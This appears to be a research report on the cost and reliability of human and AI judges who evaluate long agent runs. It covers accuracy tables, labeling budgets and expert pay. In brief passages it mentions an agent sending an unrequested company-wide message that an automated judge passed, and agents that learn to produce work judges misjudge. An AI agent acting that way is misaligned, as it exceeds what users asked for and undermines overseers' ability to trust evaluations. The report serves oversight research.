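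Judges often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a similar finding from 36 people who oversaw a coding agent. They ran generic checks that could not reveal the hidden defects, then felt confident in the result.

How much AI help improves people's accuracy depends on the form of the help. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims that an AI model was unsure about. Showing them only the evidence the model had found raised their accuracy from 71% to 79% when the model's own verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64% with the evidence and 62% without help. Other forms of help improved accuracy more when the model was right but did more harm when it was wrong, and didn't improve accuracy overall. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse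 Tasks* (2026) tested another cautious form of help, showing people the model's two most likely answers. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points when the model was right and didn't change significantly when it was wrong.

People can also benefit from an AI model's recommendations if the model is more accurate than they are. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes people checking legal requirements in lawsuits where the defendant had not responded. The AI assistant did better than unassisted people on every requirement, and people using it generally did better still. They caught most of its wrong recommendations but followed some.

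Suppose an AI's help raises a judge's accuracy by 10 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 20 points when the AI is wrong. The help then improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. If AI models make more mistakes on longer runs, the same help could raise accuracy on one-hour tasks but lower it on one-week tasks, where judges most need to save time.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses an AI model as a reviewer to illustrate how misplaced trust can lose more time than it saves. When the reviewer overrated the reliability of draft reports, it spent 21 fewer minutes checking each one, but a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. If each error is assumed to waste 600 minutes, that is an average of 135 minutes lost per draft. The researchers wrote these amounts of time into the reviewer's instructions, so the result illustrates the trade-off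 but doesn't measure human behavior. They also cite evidence from AI code review that removing misleading descriptions restored fault detection, while warning about them did not. A similar precaution for human judges would be to hide the agent's claims of success until the judges have given a first verdict.

### Automated judges

Replacing the person with an AI model lowers almost every term at once. *AgentHorizon* tests how well this works on computer tasks with a median of 121 steps. People recorded all the runs, and the researchers created failures by pairing a recording with the instruction for a slightly different task. These are the results on the harder items for three of the judges:

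| Judge | Valid runs accepted | Faulty runs rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, searching the record with tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, searching the record with tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, given the whole record at once | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |

Judges with similar average scores can make very different errors. If half of an agent's runs are valid, 12% of the runs that GPT-5.5 accepts are faulty, compared with 29% for Qwen. A developer who trains an agent on accepted runs would therefore reinforce many more mistakes if Qwen were the judge. The judges had particular trouble with harmful side effects. GPT-5.5 identified 24% of them as such, and no other judge using tools identified more than 12%.

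The average column is also the judge's accuracy at comparing a valid run with a faulty one, if it assesses them separately and guesses when both get the same verdict. At 80.9% accuracy, a comparison provides about 0.3 bits. GPT-5.5 cost $0.40 per run, or $0.80 per comparison, so a bit costs about $2.70. In the earlier example of a person who earned $60 an hour and took 20 minutes per comparison, a bit cost $58. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, and newer models are probably more accurate.

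The reported four hours of human effort per recording covers designing the task and recording it, not judging it. Reviews took another 3.15 hours, including 15 minutes to check the recording against the wrong instruction and classify the mistake. At $60 an hour, those 15 minutes would cost $15, or 37 times as much as GPT-5.5's verdict.

People also found many of the recordings hard to judge. Of 850 recordings that should have been correct, 462 needed arbitration, and the researchers excluded 327 of those because they couldn't resolve the concerns. They did not measure agreement between independent reviewers, so we don't know how accurate a person would be on the remaining items.

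AgentHorizon doesn't report accuracy by length. GPT-5.5 scored 92.6% on the easier items and 80.9% on the harder ones, but the two groups had similar median lengths (118 and 122 steps), so something other than length made the harder items difficult.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) cites results for web-browsing agents in which three automated judges recognized 84 to 88% of successes on the shortest third of runs but only 18 to 48% on the longest third. Two of the judges used older models, GPT-4o and its smaller version, and the longest group included runs that had reached a step limit. The paper notes that length may not be the cause of the drop. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) compared judges on the longest quarter of runs in each dataset and found that accuracy in locating the first error fell more than accuracy in rating individual steps. Stronger models generally lost less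 accuracy.

A judge's accuracy also depends on what it sees. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, put faults into the records of a simulated customer-support agent. Some changed what the agent did but not its final reply. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34 to 76% of these runs, depending on the fault, but it flagged the original runs just as often because their requests and replies were identical. When told to check every step, the same model flagged every fault of these kinds and none of 100 clean runs. This support desk is much simpler than most agent work, but the test shows why developers need clean versions of faulty runs to check whether a judge is detecting faults or just flagging runs indiscriminately.

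### Human labels for checking the judge

Developers still need people to measure a judge's errors, and measuring them once may not be enough. Suppose a judge accepts 88% of successful short runs and rejects 90% of failures. A developer can use these rates to correct an agent's measured success rate. Now suppose another agent produces long runs and succeeds half the time, and the judge still rejects 90% of failures but accepts only 36% of successes. The judge accepts 23% of this agent's runs, and correcting that figure with the short-run rates gives a success rate of 17% instead of 50%.

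The analysis cited in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* found such errors in real data. When researchers corrected one agent's results with error rates from other agents, they overestimated some success rates by up to 10 percentage points and underestimated others by up to 19. A separate check for each agent and range of lengths would avoid much of this error but would require more labels.

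Estimating the share of successes a judge recognizes to within five percentage points takes about 250 successful runs if the share is near 80%, and estimating the share of failures it rejects takes about 250 failed runs. If a person spends ten minutes understanding each task and 108 minutes reading each record, labeling all 500 runs takes 983 hours and costs $59,000 at $60 an hour. This cost doesn't grow with the number of runs the judge later grades, but checking the judge separately on four ranges of length would quadruple it.

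Actual checks are often smaller or cover easier material. *WorldBench* (2026) compared three judges with human labels on 400 items and found kappas between 0.76 and 0.81, but the judges assessed emails and notes, not whole runs. *ParaAgent* (2026) checked a judge on 100 human-labeled runs before using it to reward an agent in training. The judge agreed with people on 81 to 89% of verdicts, depending on the question. With 100 runs, the lower figure has a margin of error of about eight points. The labels also came from reference runs, and a trained agent may learn to produce work that the judge misjudges in new ways. A developer would need fresh labels during training to notice these errors.

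More accurate judges seem to produce better agents. In the training experiments of *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), ranking the judges by accuracy gave the same order as ranking the agents trained with them by performance. Checking the judge is therefore a good use of scarce human time, provided the human labels are reliable. For *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which has runs of hundreds of steps, a reviewer labeled runs before seeing the original annotator's answers, so that comparing the two sets of labels could reveal disagreements.

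### Measures that need no judge

Tests can show whether a program works, and they can also help agents fix faults before a judge sees the output. In LH-Bench, agents corrected 70% of 590 errors during their runs. They fixed more than 85% of syntax, type and build errors, which produce specific error messages, but only one of six configuration errors. A human judge then has fewer obvious faults to find, though the remaining ones may be subtler.

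But comparisons of pass-or-fail results often end in a tie. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) compared agents on five families of tests and found that 75% of comparisons on individual tasks were ties. Also comparing how quickly each agent made progress reduced this to about 35%. The method uses a log of when each run reached each level of completion and needs no human verdicts.

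There are several ways to turn progress into a preference, and they can give opposite results. Suppose a task has four equal parts. Agent A finishes three of them at steps 10, 20 and 30 but never completes the fourth. Agent B finishes all four, at steps 15, 25, 40 and 60. One of Diaz's measures uses the highest level of progress at which the agents differ, so it ranks B higher. Another compares them at every level and weights each level by its share of the task. It ranks A higher because A was faster on three quarters of the task, even though A never finished. A developer has to decide which kind of progress matters before using the result.

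With fewer ties, a developer needs fewer tasks to tell two agents apart, which lowers n. Using the second measure, Diaz found statistically significant differences between the AI models in 78% of pairs, compared with 58% using success rates. The measure showed no significant differences when Diaz treated runs from the same model as if they came from different ones, so the extra differences are probably not noise. The strongest evidence that the measures rank agents correctly comes from simple simulated environments where Diaz knew the true order.

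The measures are based on the assumptions that logged milestones represent real progress and that faster is better. Some test results recorded only success and the number of steps, so the measures could rank one successful run above another only if it was shorter. An agent that skipped its final checks could therefore rank above one that took another 20 steps to make sure its work was safe.

Tests, proof checkers and progress scores also detect only what someone specified in advance. A program can pass its tests but be hard to maintain. In one AgentHorizon item, the agent sent a project update to a company-wide channel, although the user had not requested this. A script that checked only whether the project's status had changed would have passed the run. The automated judge, which used Claude Opus 4.7, did pass it.

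## A worked estimate from ten-minute tasks to one-week tasks

Nobody seems to have timed the same judges on tasks of ten minutes, an hour, a day and a week, so any figure for week-long work is an extrapolation. The best starting point is GDPval, where graders took 109 minutes to judge work that took professionals 404 minutes on average. The calculation below extends that one point along two curves, where L is the task length in minutes:

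constant review ratio: judging time = 0.27 × L

square-root growth: judging time = 109 × √(L / 404)

The review ratio stays constant if judges check everything to the same depth, however much there is. The square root has no special theoretical basis, but it represents slower growth, in which a task four times as long takes only twice as long to judge. That could happen if longer tasks produce relatively compact deliverables, or if judges can check only a sample of the work.

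GDPval's cost of $86 per judgment works out to $47 an hour. At that rate, 10,000 comparisons cost:

| Task length | Judging time, constant ratio | Cost | Judging time, square root | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2.7 minutes | $21,000 | 17 minutes | $134,000 |
| 1 hour | 16 minutes | $127,000 | 42 minutes | $329,000 |
| 7 hours | 1.9 hours | $890,000 | 1.9 hours | $870,000 |
| 40 hours | 10.8 hours | $5.1 million | 4.4 hours | $2.1 million |

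For the 40-hour tasks, the judges would work about 108,000 hours with a constant ratio and 44,000 hours with square-root growth. The longest tasks are 240 times as long as the shortest, and they would take 240 times as much judging time with a constant ratio and about 15 times as much with square-root growth.

### How well the curves fit other timings

Annotators for Pisupati and colleagues spent about 20 minutes on a customer-service run and 30 minutes on a data-analysis run. A person could probably handle one of those customer requests in about ten minutes. For a task of that length, the constant ratio gives less than three minutes of judging, while the square root gives 17, which is closer to the 20 minutes the annotators spent.

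This is weak evidence, because the annotators were checking errors that an AI model had flagged, not comparing deliverables. Results from other studies are far from both curves. Marking up one run on a one-hour programming task took two hours. Comparing deliverables from 28.9-hour freelance projects took 17 minutes, while the two curves predict 7.8 and 3.8 hours for projects of that length. These studies differ in too many other ways for a line fitted through them to show the effect of task length.

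Timings for short tasks also can't show how long judging takes for a 40-hour task. Suppose judging takes a fixed 15 minutes plus 23% of the task length. This rule fits the GDPval point and gives 17 minutes for a ten-minute task, the same as the square-root rule. But for a 40-hour task it gives 9.6 hours, close to the constant-ratio estimate. The timings for video clips and books also suggested a fixed amount plus linear growth, so the lower estimate for week-long tasks needs more evidence than the short agent runs provide.

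Using averages as the starting point causes a smaller error. Task lengths in GDPval vary widely, with a median of 5 hours, a mean of 9.49 and a standard deviation of 13.75, according to Patwardhan and colleagues. If judging time grows with the square root of task length, the average judging time is less than the judging time for a task of average length. If task lengths are lognormal with that spread, the square-root curve should be about 15% higher, which would put the judging time for a 40-hour task at 5.1 hours. The constant ratio doesn't need this correction.

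### What expert judges cost now

A rate of $47 an hour is close to the middle of the current market. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, from AITraining.jobs, a job board that tracks companies hiring people to train AI models, gives a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates in December 2026, with typical pay between $35 and $150. But week-long professional work may need more specialized judges. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gives a median of $90 an hour for mathematics and science roles open to US residents. In AITraining.jobs' *Coding Expert, AI Trainer at Sovrano AI, up to $100/hr*, one company advertises up to $100 an hour for checking whether coding agents' software changes are correct, which is almost exactly the kind of judging priced here.

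Rates also differ widely between companies. In law, medicine and finance, the data company Surge AI advertises a median of $300 an hour to US residents, while Volga Partners advertises $24. The jobs may differ, so a developer may not get the same judgment at the lower rate. Recruiters offer civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Actual pay may be lower than these advertised rates.

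Developers who hire experts through an intermediary pay more than the expert earns. Mercor, one of the largest intermediaries, pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and reported in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). If that share applies to judging, a developer pays about 1.5 times the expert's wage. The table gives the cost of 10,000 comparisons of 40-hour tasks.

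| Expert's hourly pay | Developer's hourly cost | Constant ratio | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| $47, with no intermediary | $47 | $5.1 million | $2.1 million |
| $50, median of all advertised rates | $75 | $8.1 million | $3.3 million |
| $90, median for mathematics and science | $135 | $14.6 million | $6.0 million |
| $300, Surge AI's median for law, medicine and finance | $450 | $49 million | $20 million |

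At $135 an hour, one comparison costs about $1,460 with a constant ratio and $600 with square-root growth. Some developers already pay that much for one piece of training data. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that in China, a record of every operation someone performs in a work task can sell for around 10,000 yuan, or about $1,480. But such a record shows how to do the task, so a model may learn more from it than from a single verdict.

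### What developers spend on human data

Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, and about 91% of it, roughly $560 million, came from AI model developers. By July, the company said it had reached $2 billion in annual recurring revenue (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*). The six largest Chinese AI laboratories together spend about $500 million a year with US data-labeling companies, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

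These totals include written examples, rubrics and simulated workplaces as well as comparisons, so they can't show how many comparisons developers buy. But $14.6 million is a modest sum in this market, less than 3% of what developers paid Mercor in six months. It is also small compared with computing costs. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $14.6 million every three hours.

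A smaller developer or a university group might be unable to afford the same bill. Large developers also need data on many kinds of work. If 10,000 comparisons covered only one occupation and the ratio stayed constant, covering GDPval's 44 occupations would cost $640 million, more than developers paid Mercor in the first half of the year.

### Adding disagreement

So far, the estimate assumes that a verdict on a week-long task is as informative as one on a short task. If agreement fell from 72% to 60%, a developer would need 2.3 times as many comparisons to get the same information, or about 23,000. At $135 an hour, the cost would rise from $14.6 million to $33.7 million with a constant ratio, and from $6.0 million to $13.8 million with square-root growth.

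Suppose judges of ten-minute tasks earn $50 an hour and agree 72% of the time, while judges of 40-hour tasks earn $90 an hour and agree 60% of the time. The cost of getting the same amount of information then rises about 1,000-fold if judging time grows in proportion to task length, or 65-fold if it grows with the square root of task length. The drop in agreement is only an assumption, and GDPval's graders agreed about as often as judges of much shorter work.

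Using three judges per pair would triple the original cost, to $43.7 million with a constant ratio or $17.9 million with square-root growth. Assigning the judges to separate pairs usually yields more information per hour of judging, but it requires more agent runs. At 60% agreement, a developer could get the same information from 23,000 pairs with one judge each or from about 11,300 pairs decided by a majority of three judges. The second plan needs 34,000 judgments instead of 23,000, but only half as many runs. It is cheaper if a run costs more than about $670 with a constant ratio, or $280 with square-root growth. Long tasks could therefore reverse the usual advice against having several people judge the same pair.

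The estimate leaves out the cost of these runs. With one judge per pair and two runs per comparison, 10,000 comparisons require 20,000 runs. At a made-up price of $300 each, the runs would cost $6 million, as much as the judging does with square-root growth.

### Applying two measured savings

Using one reading for three verdicts more than halved the time per verdict for book summaries, and it could save about as much here. Suppose again that graders spent 30 of GDPval's 109 minutes understanding the task and 39.5 minutes on each of the two deliverables. With three deliverables, a grader would need 148.5 minutes to give three verdicts, or 49.5 minutes per verdict.

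Because the three verdicts overlap, they carry at most 2.6 bits of information instead of three. After allowing for this, the same information costs 47% less, falling from $14.6 million to $7.7 million with a constant ratio and from $6.0 million to $3.2 million with square-root growth. The developer also needs 42% fewer runs. These savings assume that understanding the task takes up the same share of the judging time on longer tasks, and that judges still remember the first deliverable when they finish the third. With a constant ratio, the three deliverables would take nearly 15 hours to judge.

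Highlighting key moments for the judge would save less. If each verdict carried 43% more information but took 39% longer, as with the robot videos, 7,000 comparisons would provide as much information as 10,000 do now, and the judging bill would fall by only 3%. Most of the saving would come from needing 6,000 fewer runs, which at $300 each would save $1.8 million.

### Finding enough judges

How soon the verdicts arrive depends on the number of qualified people and their free hours, as well as on money. Many of these jobs are part-time. For example, AITraining.jobs' *Technical Interviewer, AI Expert at Weekday, $50–$60/hr* is a contract for about 10 hours a week. The table shows how quickly judges could complete 10,000 comparisons of 40-hour tasks.

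| | Constant ratio | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons per week, working 40 hours | 3.7 | 9.0 |
| Comparisons per week, working 10 hours | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Full-time judges needed to finish in four weeks | 670 | 280 |
| Judges needed at 10 hours a week | 2,700 | 1,100 |

The industry as a whole has enough people to judge the tasks. Handshake AI, a competitor of Mercor, employs about 800 experts full time (虎嗅网, *大模型数据的隐秘江湖*, 2026). If all of them could judge the tasks, they would finish in three and a half weeks, assuming a constant ratio. Mercor's network has more than five million experts, according to its chief executive (Foody, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, 2026), but that figure doesn't show how many are available in a given week.

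Supply looks much tighter within a single field. Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States. If Mercor's experts were spread evenly across them, each occupation would have about 6,000. OpenAI selected fewer than 10% of applicants to write tasks for GDPval, and at that rate about 600 per occupation would qualify. The real distribution is surely uneven, with plenty of programmers and perhaps only a few experts in a narrow engineering specialty.

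GDPval had at least five such experts in every occupation. Suppose a developer spreads 10,000 comparisons evenly over the 44 occupations and has only five judges in one of them, each working 10 hours a week. Their 227 comparisons would take 49 weeks with a constant ratio, or 20 weeks with square-root growth. The five judges might work longer hours for higher pay, but the developer can't quickly train a sixth to have ten years of experience.

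Pressure to find people quickly can also reduce quality. 虎嗅网's article describes a Chinese order worth 5 million yuan (about $740,000) that passed through layers of subcontractors until the pay was only 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The suppliers labeled the first 5% carefully and padded out the rest. A buyer who inspected only the first batch would have missed this, and the order's high price would not have guaranteed expert work. Developers have started to train models with and without a supplier's data to see whether the data helps, but they run this test after they have paid for a batch.

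### How old the model is when the verdicts arrive

A developer who waits 49 weeks gets verdicts on a model that is nearly a year old. If the length of tasks agents can do doubles every four months, the newest agents will by then handle tasks about seven times as long. They will also make different mistakes. A reward model trained on the old comparisons may penalize faults that have become rare and miss the ones that now matter.

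Even with a four-week collection period, task lengths would grow by about 17% before the last verdict. That is probably tolerable for a single round of training, but some methods collect new comparisons each time the model improves. These rounds have to happen one after another, because the next pairs don't exist until the retrained model has finished its runs.

Hiring more people shortens each round only up to a point. Even if every comparison had its own judge, each judge would need 10.8 hours for a 40-hour task, or about a day and a half of full-time work, assuming the ratio of judging time to task length stays constant. Someone who works 10 hours a week would need more than a week. Splitting each comparison among several people would shorten the wait but add to the total hours.

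### Which assumption matters most

The base case in the next table is 10,000 comparisons of 40-hour tasks, with one judge per pair, 72% agreement and a cost of $135 an hour. Each other row changes one assumption and excludes the cost of the agent runs.

| Assumption | Constant ratio | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | $14.6 million | $6.0 million |
| $47 an hour | $5.1 million | $2.1 million |
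| $450 an hour | $49 million | $20 million |
| GDPval tasks took 9.49 hours, not 404 minutes | $10.3 million | $5.0 million |
| Agreement falls to 60% | $33.7 million | $13.8 million |
| Three judges per pair | $43.7 million | $17.9 million |
| Three deliverables per task | $7.7 million | $3.2 million |
| 64,832 comparisons, as for the Reddit summaries | $94 million | $39 million |
| Judges read both records in full | $216 million | $34 million |
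| Judges stop after 30 minutes | $0.7 million | $0.7 million |

The estimate depends most on how much of the work judges have to inspect. With a constant ratio of comparison time to task length, the last two rows differ by a factor of 320, while pay varies far less. The full-record figures start from the annotation time for programming runs, which implies that comparing two runs of a one-hour task takes about four hours. For a 40-hour task, that becomes 160 hours with a constant ratio and 25 hours with square-root growth.

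Records probably grow at a rate between these two. Across the two versions of OSWorld, the test of agents operating a desktop computer, the number of steps grew roughly as task length to the power 0.61. At that rate, comparing two full records of a 40-hour task would take about 38 hours, and the total cost would be $51 million. But this exponent is based on only two points, and it doesn't account for how much text each step contains.

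The 30-minute limit can save judging time even if judges are quite inaccurate. With a constant ratio, a half-hour verdict would need to be right only about 57% of the time to provide as much information per hour as a full review at 83% accuracy. But at 57% accuracy, the developer would need about 216,000 pairs instead of 10,000. At $300 a run, producing them would cost $130 million, nearly nine times the cost of judging in the base case.
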